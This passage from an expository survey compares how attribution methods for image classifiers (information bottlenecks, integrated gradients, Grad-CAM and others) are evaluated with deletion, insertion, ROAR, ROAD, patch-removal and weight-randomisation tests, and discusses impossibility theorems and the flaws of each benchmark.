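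The score uses both orders for a good reason. If only the important tiles were removed first, a method could score well by finding tiles that disrupt the network, even if they contain nothing meaningful. Removing unimportant tiles first also rewards it for finding regions that are enough for the class. But the score still favors maps that mark all of the redundant evidence. Suppose the photograph of two dogs is divided into four tiles, one for each dog and two of background. A map that scores both dogs above the background gets 0.5. A bottleneck that keeps one dog and scores the other level with the background gets 0.25 on average, and a map of zeros, as from occlusion, gets 0. The scores differ even though each map correctly measures what it is supposed to measure.

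The third measure, the bounding-box ratio, uses boxes that people drew around the objects. If a box contains n pixels, the ratio is the share of the n highest-scoring pixels that lie inside it. Schulz and colleagues calculated it for 11,849 images whose boxes covered less than a third of the picture. These are their results for ResNet-50:

| Method | Degradation, 8-pixel tiles | Degradation, 14-pixel tiles | Bounding-box ratio |
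|---|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck, β = 10/k | 0.572 | 0.571 | 0.620 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.468 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.465 |
| Readout bottleneck | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.484 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.424 | 0.372 |
| Occlusion, 14-pixel square | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.341 |
| Random scores | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 |

Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with a modified form of backpropagation. It scored slightly lower than the bottleneck with small tiles and slightly higher with large ones. On VGG-16, the bottleneck scored higher with both sizes, 0.582 to 0.555 with small tiles and 0.585 to 0.576 with large ones.

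These degradation scores are weak evidence that the bottleneck is better than Guided Grad-CAM. Schulz and colleagues chose the bottleneck's settings, including β, by searching for the best degradation score, but used the developers' recommended settings for the competing methods. This tuning could easily account for the bottleneck's 0.007 lead over Guided Grad-CAM, though probably not for its much larger lead over occlusion and integrated gradients.

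The bottleneck has a large lead on the bounding-box ratio, but this ratio measures how well a map locates the object, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. At β = 100/k the ratio was still 0.574, although the masks at that setting make the network misclassify most images. The ranking also depends on the localisation measure. Schulz and colleagues considered the share of all attribution that falls inside the box, but rejected it because plain gradient maps then came first on ResNet-50, owing to a few pixels with extreme scores.

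Zhang and colleagues object that the bounding-box ratio ignores how much attribution falls outside the box. A map with scores of 1 inside and 0.25 everywhere else gets a perfect ratio. Their alternative, the effective heat ratio, divides the attribution inside the box by the number of pixels above a threshold, and averages the result over many thresholds. They used it to compare InputIBA, their pixel-level bottleneck, with other methods on VGG-16:

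| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Effective heat ratio (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InputIBA | 0.710 | 0.045 | 0.476 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.713 | 0.090 | 0.356 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.703 | 0.133 | 0.283 |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.676 | 0.135 | 0.421 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.358 | 0.210 | 0.155 |

InputIBA, the original bottleneck and Grad-CAM have practically the same insertion scores, given standard errors of 0.004 to 0.005. InputIBA clearly has the best deletion score. The fine detail of its maps cannot fully explain this, because integrated gradients also produces pixel-level maps and has the worst deletion score in the table.

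The effective heat ratio is also flawed, because it depends on the scale of a map's scores. In one of Zhang and colleagues' artificial examples, a map with scores of 0.25 inside the box and 0 outside gets a much lower ratio than one with scores of 1 inside and 0 outside. The measure therefore favours methods whose masks are close to all-or-nothing, which may have helped both InputIBA and extremal perturbation.

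Yi and colleagues calculated deletion scores for 5,000 random ImageNet images on VGG19 and reported the averages only in bar charts. Maps of pointwise mutual information had the lowest average among the perturbation and mask-based methods they tested, whether they filled the deleted pixels with grey or used an inpainting network. With inpainting, these maps also beat saliency maps, LIME and KernelSHAP. Information gain also did well, even though it isn't tied to the class whose probability the test measures. Yi and colleagues suggest that regions which distinguish the most probable classes also carry much of the overall information.

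Replacing the sampler's fillings with black, noise or the patch's average colour made the deletion scores worse, which fits the argument above that the advantage comes from the filling, not the logarithm.

### Impossibility theorems

Integrated gradients satisfies several mathematical conditions, or axioms, that seem desirable for any attribution method. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that two of these conditions together can make a method useless for some common purposes. The conditions are:

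- Completeness, already described for integrated gradients: the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input gets the score that its own function would get alone.

Integrated gradients meets both conditions, and so does SHAP, a group of methods based on Shapley values.

The theorem concerns someone who wants to know how the output changes when one input changes a little. For example, suppose a model depends only on the brightness of one pixel, which is 0.8 in the image and 0 in the baseline. The output is 0.1 for the baseline and 0.5 for the image, so completeness gives the pixel a score of 0.4. Three different models fit this score:

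- The output rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.5 and keeps rising, so brightening the pixel increases it.
- The output rises to 0.7 at a brightness of 0.6 and then falls, so brightening the pixel decreases it.
- The output reaches 0.5 at a brightness of 0.6 and stays there, so brightening the pixel has no effect.

The attribution score depends on both the baseline and the image, while the user's question is about the model's behaviour close to the image. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any score and any two ways a model could behave near the image, a rich enough set of models contains one model with each behaviour, and the input gets that score under both. The set must include models that are piecewise linear away from the image, which neural networks can represent. The baseline must also be far enough from the image for the two models to differ in between.

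It follows that no rule based on the score can reliably tell the two behaviours apart. Let the rule's sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that it recognises that behaviour, and let its specificity be the same for the second. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the rule is no better than guessing. Shapley values and integrated gradients cannot distinguish the two photographs at the start of this section, which shows a similar ambiguity for larger changes.

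The theorem covers the worst case, and the networks people train might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. For the simple curves axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution, they prove that for certain baselines the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of change in 25% to 50% of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of three image datasets, including MNIST, and tested whether the scores of single pixels predicted which way the output would move, or whether it would move much at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing.

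This experiment is limited evidence against attribution maps. People use the maps to find important regions, whereas the experiment changed one pixel at a time, by at most a tenth of its range in most of the reported results. Such a small change usually has very little effect. But the theorem also extends to groups of inputs.

### Why escaping the theorem is not enough

Most of the information-theoretic methods are outside the theorem's scope. In the first photograph, the pointwise mutual information of the two patches adds up to 0 bits, but removing both loses 6.6 bits, so the method isn't complete. Bottleneck scores aren't complete either. Zhu and colleagues' method for image-text models is an exception because it is a form of integrated gradients.

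But the theorem gives only one reason why a method might fail. It doesn't apply to a map of random numbers, for example, because such a map is not complete. The theorem also doesn't cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) or LIME, yet in the experiments on images these were also close to random guessing. They sometimes did much better on tables of data with about ten inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues suggest this is because the models for such data are simpler.

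Plain gradients are guaranteed to show whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in the input. Bilodeau and colleagues write that no one has established mathematically when methods that search for masks or hide regions at random are reliable.

They recommend deciding on the exact question and then testing it directly on the model. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and someone wants to know whether a 5% change in one input can change the output by more than 1%. By their formula, the chance of detecting such an effect with n random trials is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five trials give 92%. For ten inputs that can change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, reaching 90% takes about 20,000 trials. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this method cannot replace a map of the whole image. It is practical for checking one suspicion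 raised by a map, such as whether hiding both dogs would change the decision.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They add a third condition, that an input without any effect on the model must score zero, and use a stronger form of linearity, in which the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Any method that meets all three conditions must then give

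derivative × (input − baseline) + remainder.

If the model is exactly linear, the remainder is zero and all such methods agree. Otherwise, its size is at most proportional to the model's curvature times the number of inputs. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 inputs, so this bound allows the methods to differ greatly for a strongly curved network.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity in their own framework, because they consider it reasonable for any attribution method. Pointwise mutual information is not linear. Suppose a patch raises one classifier's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, which is 2 bits, and leaves another's at 0.8, which is 0 bits. If the two classifiers are averaged, the patch raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, which is 0.68 bits, whereas linearity requires 1 bit. Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. Linearity is convenient for combining models,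 but a measure of evidence based on ratios need not be linear.

### Putting probability into gradient methods

Some newer methods keep the derivatives but use information theory to decide where to calculate them. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) replaces the baseline image of integrated gradients with a baseline prediction that gives every class the same probability and so has maximum entropy. The method starts from the image and gradually changes the pixels to bring the classifier's output closer to this prediction. It accumulates derivatives along this path, as integrated gradients does.

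The outputs should follow the shortest path according to Fisher–Rao geometry, which measures distances between probability distributions. The square roots of the probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere, because their squares add up to 1, and the shortest path is an arc on that sphere. For example, the halfway point between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) is about (0.72, 0.28), compared with (0.70, 0.30) on a straight line. At each step, the method limits both the KL divergence between successive predictions and the change in the pixels. It also discourages speckled changes to the image.

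The baseline prediction avoids the arbitrary choice of a black or grey image, but a classifier can be undecided about an image that isn't empty. In an example without the penalties for speckle, the entropy rose substantially while the picture still looked much like the original. The path also often ends before the prediction reaches the even distribution. On ResNet-50, the final prediction was on average 2.4 nats of KL divergence from the even distribution, even without the limit on pixel changes, whereas a completely certain prediction would be 6.9 nats away. The scores add up to the difference between the image and the end of the path, so the point of comparison varies from image to image.

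Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six networks. FRInGe had the best average on five of them in a modified insertion test, which subtracts a penalty when the share of attribution restored differs from the share of confidence restored. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, against 0.443 for integrated gradients and 0.577 for BlurIG, a variant that starts from a blurred image. BlurIG did better on ordinary insertion (0.563 against 0.492) and deletion (0.096 against 0.130). They suggest that BlurIG benefits because these tests also use blurring. They tuned FRInGe's settings on some of the evaluation images, although not on the modified insertion score.

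It is unclear how much Fisher–Rao geometry contributes to FRInGe's performance. Without the penalties for speckle, using it to choose pixel changes scored 0.399 on ResNet-18, slightly below the 0.414 for ordinary derivatives. The large improvement came only with the penalties, which the researchers did not test with ordinary derivatives on the full set of images. A simpler version, which only distinguishes the chosen class from all others, beat the full method on ordinary insertion and deletion on five of the six networks, so tracking the whole distribution seems to add little to the ranking of pixels. FRInGe took 44 to 319 seconds per image on a fast graphics card, compared with 2 to 15 seconds for integrated gradients with 300 steps.

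Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025), in *Sampling Matters in Explanations*, change the images over which a method averages its derivatives. They argue that SmoothGrad's noisy copies are unlike natural images, so they instead set about 70% of the pixels to zero at random and average the absolute derivatives over many such copies. They aim to maximise "explanation certainty", the probability of the image given its map, and derive a lower bound on this probability that rises with the mutual information between image and map.

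The argument has gaps. It relies on treating an image's pixels as independent, and it ends by maximising an upper bound on the mutual information, which doesn't ensure that the mutual information itself is high. An image with 70% of its pixels blacked out is also hardly natural, although ResNet50's internal features for such images were closer to those for ordinary images than its features for noisy images were.

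The objective is a more serious problem. Luo and colleagues tested their method on 100 images by measuring the mutual information between image and map, and their method scored higher than SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and plain gradients on every network. But they had used the same quantity to choose how many pixels to drop. Mutual information with the image also doesn't measure faithfulness, because a map that copied the image would get the highest possible score without using the classifier.

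## Tests of faithfulness that remove pixels

The most common tests of faithfulness remove the pixels that a map ranks highly and measure how the classifier's output changes. Independent researchers have mostly used them on gradient-based methods. Their work matters for information-theoretic methods mainly because it shows how far to trust the deletion and insertion scores that developers report for their own methods.

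### What a deletion score can show

A low deletion score means that altering the highest-ranked pixels, in rank order and with the chosen filling, quickly lowers the class probability. The score does not show whether the probability fell because those pixels contained evidence for the class or because the alteration itself disrupted the classification.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how much accuracy can fall because altered images look unfamiliar to a network. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore contained most of what a classifier needs, and most of the original drop occurred because the altered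 images looked unfamiliar. *AttributionLab* (2023), which uses artificial networks with a known correct explanation, also found that insertion results change when the test feeds a network data it has not seen before.

### How the filling affects the ranking

In *Back to the Baseline* (2025), Picard, Boissin and colleagues calculated deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50. They used over 2,000 ImageNet images and replaced the removed pixels with 11 different fillings, such as black, noise and the local average colour. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the filling.

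They also prove that this happens even for a linear model. Suppose the class score is 3a + b, with pixel values a = 0.2 and b = 0.9. Setting a pixel to zero removes its contribution, which is 0.6 for a and 0.9 for b, so b matters more. Adding random noise to a pixel changes the score by the noise times the weight, whatever the pixel's value, so a matters three times as much as b. Picard and colleagues show that integrated gradients, occlusion, RISE and the product of gradient and input get the best possible deletion score with zero filling, while saliency maps and SmoothGrad get it with added noise. A developer who hides pixels the same way as the test therefore starts with an advantage.

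Insertion rankings were more stable, but Picard and colleagues attributed this to the test's reliance on out-of-distribution images. An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of filling. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, judged by how far the network's internal features were from those of the nearest training image. For deletion, 80% of the score came from the early steps, when the image still looked fairly normal. Insertion scores therefore mostly measure how quickly a map makes a very strange image recognisable, which depends less on the filling.

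None of the fillings removed information thoroughly while keeping the image close to the training data. Most weren't neutral, since the network confidently assigned a class to an image containing only filling. Picard and colleagues suggest computing a separate filling for each network, an image that brings all the inputs to the network's last layer close to zero. This balanced the two aims better, but a better balance doesn't guarantee that the resulting ranking of methods is correct.

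They reject inpainting for these tests because it can restore the background that a classifier relies on, such as the water that the boat classifier recognises. A map that correctly highlights this background would then get a poor deletion score. Yi and colleagues' maps of pointwise mutual information did well with both grey filling and inpainting, which is somewhat reassuring because the two methods fail in different ways.

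Blücher and colleagues proposed a measure called SRG to make rankings agree across fillings. Picard and colleagues tested it with more methods and fillings and found that some of the disagreement remained.

### A medical example

The choice of filling also matters in medicine. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven gradient-based and attention-based methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They compared three fillings with attention masking, which leaves the removed patches out of the transformer's calculations altogether. These are some of the deletion scores (lower is better):

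| Method | Black | Scan's lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights from all layers with derivatives of the class score, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM. When hidden patches were filled with black, a random ranking scored about as well as the best methods, because the black value was far outside the range of real scans and hiding almost any patch disrupted the network. When patches were hidden by attention masking instead, the random ranking was clearly the worst.

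The same two methods came first in all four columns, with similar scores, so the results support a narrower claim than Poolpol and colleagues' conclusion that rankings depend strongly on the filling. The filling most affected whether the test could distinguish a good map from a random one.

Their second finding is directly relevant to some information-theoretic methods. A deletion test usually tracks the probability of one class, which favours maps made for that class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion score with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, only slightly better than random. Information gain and MI-CAM also produce a single map for all classes, so either could score poorly simply because the test tracks only one class. The study is small, with 116 test scans and a classifier that was right 57% of the time, but the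 difference between the two scores is large.

### Retraining the classifier

Hooker and colleagues tried to remove the out-of-distribution problem by retraining. In their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), the attribution method ranks the pixels of every image in the training and test sets. They replace the top 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour, train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. They repeat this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The sooner accuracy falls, the better the ranking. Because each new network is trained on images altered in the same way, the altered test images should no longer be out of distribution.

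They applied the test, and a version that keeps the important pixels instead of removing them, to 18 methods on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. This required 540 altered datasets and 2,700 trained networks.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which blocks negative signals on the way back through the network) are popular methods, but they did worse than a random ranking on all three collections. They also did no better than a Sobel filter, an edge detector that doesn't use the network. SmoothGrad was no improvement. Two of its variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. All 18 methods were gradient-based, so the study didn't test any information-theoretic methods.

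Hooker and colleagues acknowledge two limitations. The final accuracy comes from a new network, not the one the maps explain, and it may stay high because other pixels contain the same information. For either reason, a faithful map can score poorly. For example, a faithful map for the boat classifier highlights the water. When the water is removed, the new network can learn to recognise the boats themselves, so accuracy stays high and the map gets a poor score. Similarly, if a bottleneck map or a sufficient set covers only one of two dogs, the new network can use the other dog.

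Hooker and colleagues' demonstration of ROAR shows the difference between the two kinds of test. They created data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it stayed level until they began removing the informative inputs. They take this as a success for ROAR.

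But all 16 inputs also shared a common source of noise, and the best linear model uses the 12 uninformative inputs to subtract that noise from the other four. The fitted model therefore depended on those 12 inputs, although a new model could perform adequately without them. ROAR correctly identified which inputs the task requires, but faithfulness concerns which inputs this model used, and the test without retraining came closer to showing that.

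### InputIBA's results on ROAR

Zhang and colleagues ran ROAR on their own method, InputIBA, and several others. To limit the computation, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. For integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values), accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. It dropped much earlier for InputIBA, the original information bottleneck method, Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation.

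Within the better group, Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation did slightly better than the two bottleneck methods. Zhang and colleagues, who developed InputIBA, suspected that this was because the first two methods produce smoother maps, so they blurred InputIBA's maps and repeated the test. The blurred maps did about as well as those from Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation. The researchers concluded that all four methods find important pixels. The test provides no evidence that measuring information works better than Grad-CAM, which requires much less computation.

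The improvement from blurring should also raise doubts about ROAR, because blurring a map cannot reveal anything new about the classifier.

### Why smooth maps do well

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) investigates this effect, starting from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If someone changes a map without looking at the classifier or the image again, the new map cannot contain more information about the classifier than the old one. Any improvement in the ROAR score from such a change must therefore have another source.

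They give an extreme example with two pixels, each black or white at random, where the label equals the first pixel. Depending on the model, the map marks the first pixel as important half of the time and the second pixel the other half. A classifier retrained without the marked pixel is 75% accurate on average. A map that always marks the first pixel gives no information about the model, but it lowers accuracy to 50%, a perfect ROAR score.

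An experiment on real images applied two simple filters to the maps of gradient-based methods and control rankings on three image collections. One filter blurred each map slightly, and the other replaced each score with the highest score nearby. The blur lowered accuracy after retraining in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the other filter lowered it in 74. Lower accuracy counts as a better result in this test, so most of these methods appeared to improve even though the filters added no information about the classifier.

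The shape of the removed region affects accuracy after retraining, even when the same number of pixels is removed. On a collection of bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area. Neither choice depends on the classifier. With half of the image removed, retrained accuracy was 71% for scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, it was 62% and 5%. A network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't do this when a rectangle removes the whole bird.

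This casts doubt on the original ROAR ranking. Hooker and colleagues themselves noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed scattered pixels. Information bottlenecks in deep layers, HSIC attribution and Sobol attribution all produce coarse maps, which lead to the removal of connected blocks, so they would probably also benefit. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps along with their scores. In their data, smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation between methods in accuracy after retraining.

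### When the shape of the hole reveals the class

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found a different flaw and analysed it with information theory in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR covers the object in grey. The new network then only needs to check which side the grey patch is on. Its accuracy stays at 100%, so the good map gets the worst possible score. Trained selectors can reveal the class through their choice of pixels in the same way.

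Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the image after filling. A retrained network's accuracy depends on how much information x′ contains about C, which Rong and colleagues split into three parts:

I(x′;C) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′).

The test should measure feature information, I(C;x′|M), which is what the remaining pixels reveal about the class once the mask is known. Mask information, I(C;M), is what the shape of the hole alone reveals about the class. The last part, the mitigator, is what the mask would add once the filled image is known. It is zero if the filling makes the hole obvious, because the image then already reveals the mask, but it can cancel the mask information completely if the hole is invisible.

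In the example with the object on the left or right, assuming both sides are equally likely and the mask removes the whole object, the values in bits are:

| | Grey filling | Invisible filling |
|---|---|---|
| Feature information | 0 | 0 |
| Mask information | 1 | 1 |
| Mitigator | 0 | 1 |
| Information left about the class | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 |

To see whether this happens in practice, Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 images from the masks alone. With masks from one version of integrated gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A second small network could identify nearly every pixel that had been replaced with a constant colour, so the mitigator must have been close to zero. ROAR's results on CIFAR-10 may therefore reflect the shapes of the masks more than the removed content.

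### The noisy linear filling and ROAD

The solution is a filling that is hard to spot. Rong and colleagues set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. When neighbouring pixels are both missing, their values depend on each other and the computer solves the equations together. Suppose pixels a and b are next to each other, and their known neighbours average 0.6 for a and 0.3 for b. Then

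a = 5/6 × 0.6 + b/6 and b = 5/6 × 0.3 + a/6,

which gives a ≈ 0.56 and b ≈ 0.34. Finally, they add a little random noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise the averages.

They compared eight gradient-based methods on CIFAR-10, removing either the most important pixels first or the least important first. A good method should do well in both tests. The table gives the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

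| Rankings compared | Constant filling | Noisy linear filling |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a constant, the rankings from the two removal orders were almost unrelated. Of four versions of integrated gradients, the one with SmoothGrad was the worst when the most important pixels were removed first and the best when the least important were removed first. Leaking masks explain this well, because they keep accuracy high in both tests, and high accuracy counts against a method in the first test but in its favour in the second. With the new filling, the SmoothGrad version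 came first in both tests, while the squared and variance versions came last. Hooker and colleagues found the reverse on larger images.

With the new filling, retraining also made little difference to the ranking, so Rong and colleagues dropped it. Their test, ROAD (Remove and Debias), evaluates one method on CIFAR-10 in 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. Skipping the retraining also means that the test uses the classifier the map is supposed to explain, an advantage they do not stress.

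The agreement between the tests is encouraging, but both could still be wrong. Smooth maps still do well with noisy linear filling. Song and colleagues found that blurring improved ROAD results in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more than for ROAR. Rong and colleagues did not test any information-theoretic methods, so it is unclear whether the two removal orders would agree for those, and the SEAMS results suggest they may well not.

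### Removing one patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid both the out-of-distribution problem and leaking masks by removing very little. They divide each image into 16 patches and first fine-tune the classifier with one random patch blanked out in half of the training images, so that it gets used to missing patches. The random choice of patch contains no information about the class, so the mask information is exactly zero.

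The test removes each of the 16 patches in turn and records how far the class score falls. It then ranks the patches by this drop and by their total attribution, and computes the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 is no better than chance.

The extra training changes the classifier only slightly. ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images rose from 76.1% to 76.9%. The probability it gave to the correct class changed by 0.05 on average, whereas ResNet-50 and VGG-16 differ by 0.13. Replacing the blank patches with random noise or blur also barely changed the ranking of methods, with correlations to the original ranking of 0.99 for noise and 0.96 for blur.

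Hesse and colleagues tested 23 attribution methods, none information-theoretic. Among the methods that work on any network, the best on ResNet-50 was a version of integrated gradients that averages over random baselines, but its correlation was only 0.25. Grad-CAM also did fairly well, and SmoothGrad made results worse. BagNet-33, a network built to be explainable, reached 0.80. It classifies small pieces of the image separately and adds up the results, so its calculation gives each piece a score.

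The success of integrated gradients is surprising because it failed in ROAR and in Zhang and colleagues' deletion and insertion tests. Hesse and colleagues found that methods like Grad-CAM did best when the altered images were out of distribution, while integrated gradients did best when they were not. The poor reputation of integrated gradients may therefore be partly due to the tests. However, the patches here are large, which hides how grainy its maps are.

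This test also treats the effect of removing one patch as the correct measure of importance, so occlusion with the same patches and filling would score a perfect 1 by definition. Pointwise mutual information would probably do well too, because it measures the effect of removing a single patch. For the photograph with two dogs, a bottleneck map or a sufficient set that highlights one dog would get little credit. Hesse and colleagues accept this limitation on the grounds that any explanation has to simplify the model somehow. Still, a low score for a sufficient-set method would not show that its sets were wrong.

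### Maps optimised for the test

Removal tests are least reliable when a method directly optimises what they measure. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, deliberately built a method that optimises almost exactly what an insertion test measures. Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO) searches for five nested masks that leave 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image visible, adjusting each mask to maximise the class score. It then averages the five masks to produce the attribution map.

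EQO had by far the highest insertion scores, although its maps were fragmented and hard to make sense of. To find out how it achieved this, Zhang and McMillan looked inside the network. For each original image, they switched off feature maps in the last block of layers, always choosing the one that lowered the class probability most, until the probability had halved. These are the features that the original prediction depended on. They then repeated the insertion test with the same features switched off and calculated

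ρ = insertion score with the features off / normal insertion score.

If the visible pixels work through the same features as the original image, ρ should be low. These are the results for ResNet50 on ImageNet:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.82 |
| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.43 |
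| Extremal perturbation | 0.516 | 0.149 | 0.41 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.38 |

EQO kept 82% of its insertion score without the features that had supported the original prediction. Its masks make the network reach the same answer by a different route, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting. They also ran the search on a black image, which contains no evidence for any class. EQO still got ResNet50 to output the requested class 97% of the time, because the network was recognising a pattern in the mask itself.

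ClipGrad, their remedy, blocks any step in the search that would push the network's internal activations further from their values for the original image. The version shown in the table cut the success rate on black images to 0.1% and brought ρ down to the level of other methods, but it also lost most of the gain in insertion score.

EQO had the worst deletion score in the comparison on ResNet50, so anyone who looked at both scores would have had a warning. But a poor deletion score does not prove rerouting, because a set of pixels can be genuinely sufficient without being necessary. The black image is a clearer test of rerouting.

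Zhang and McMillan did not examine any bottleneck method, but the danger is obvious, since information bottlenecks and several sufficient-set methods also adjust a mask to preserve the class. Such a search does not seem to go wrong every time. Extremal perturbation also optimises a mask, yet its ρ was normal, probably because it allows only smooth masks. Schulz and colleagues' bottleneck blurs its mask only slightly, and its noise corrected many of the network's mistakes, which shows that it can steer the network towards a chosen class.

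The measure ρ also has weaknesses. Hiding any part of an image changes the activations, and Zhang and McMillan don't say how high ρ has to be before an explanation counts as unfaithful. On a vision transformer, where they switched off patches instead of features, ρ barely separated EQO, which scored 0.45, from two established methods, which scored 0.46 and 0.47. The test with black images still separated EQO from its corrected version, by 99.5% to 0.1%. The black-image test doesn't require knowledge of the network's internal features, and developers of bottleneck and sufficient-set methods could easily add it to their evaluations.

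## Tests with a known answer, and tests with people

Removal tests have no correct map to compare against, but researchers can sometimes set up a situation in which part of the answer is known. If they scramble a network's weights, its attribution maps should change. If they add a patch that has no effect on a class score, the patch should get no attribution. Researchers can also give the maps to people and measure whether the maps help them judge the classifier.

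### Scrambling the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. The first replaces the learned weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back towards the input, and compares the map at each step with the original. The second trains a new network of the same design on images with shuffled labels, so that it memorises its training images but can only guess on new ones. A map that stays the same in either test can't be explaining what the original network learned. The paper gives the example of CT scans with randomly reassigned diagnoses, where an explanation that doesn't change can't depend on the link between a scan and its correct diagnosis.

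Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network. Yet Guided Grad-CAM had roughly matched the information bottleneck on Schulz and colleagues' degradation score, which is a removal test. Outlines are probably a good guess at what any classifier needs, so a map can do well on a removal test while depending very little on the weights.

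Integrated gradients fell in between. In a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of layers had become random. The formula explains why, since it multiplies each average derivative by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. Take four pixels with values 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8 and a black baseline:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
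|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Average derivative, trained network | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Score, trained network | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Average derivative, random network | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Score, random network | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | 0.16 |

Both maps pick out the two bright pixels and differ only in signs and sizes, although the second network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern on real images. When they ignored the signs, the ranking of pixels stayed similar to the original. When they kept the signs, the correlation with the original dropped to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. Whether integrated gradients passes the test therefore depends on whether the comparison includes the signs.

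### Results for bottleneck and pointwise mutual information maps

Schulz and colleagues ran the weight test on their own method with 200 ImageNet images. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures window by window and equals 1 if they are identical. Randomising just the last layer lowered the average similarity of the bottleneck maps by around 0.4. The drop was larger for SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs, gave similar maps even after much of the network had been randomised.

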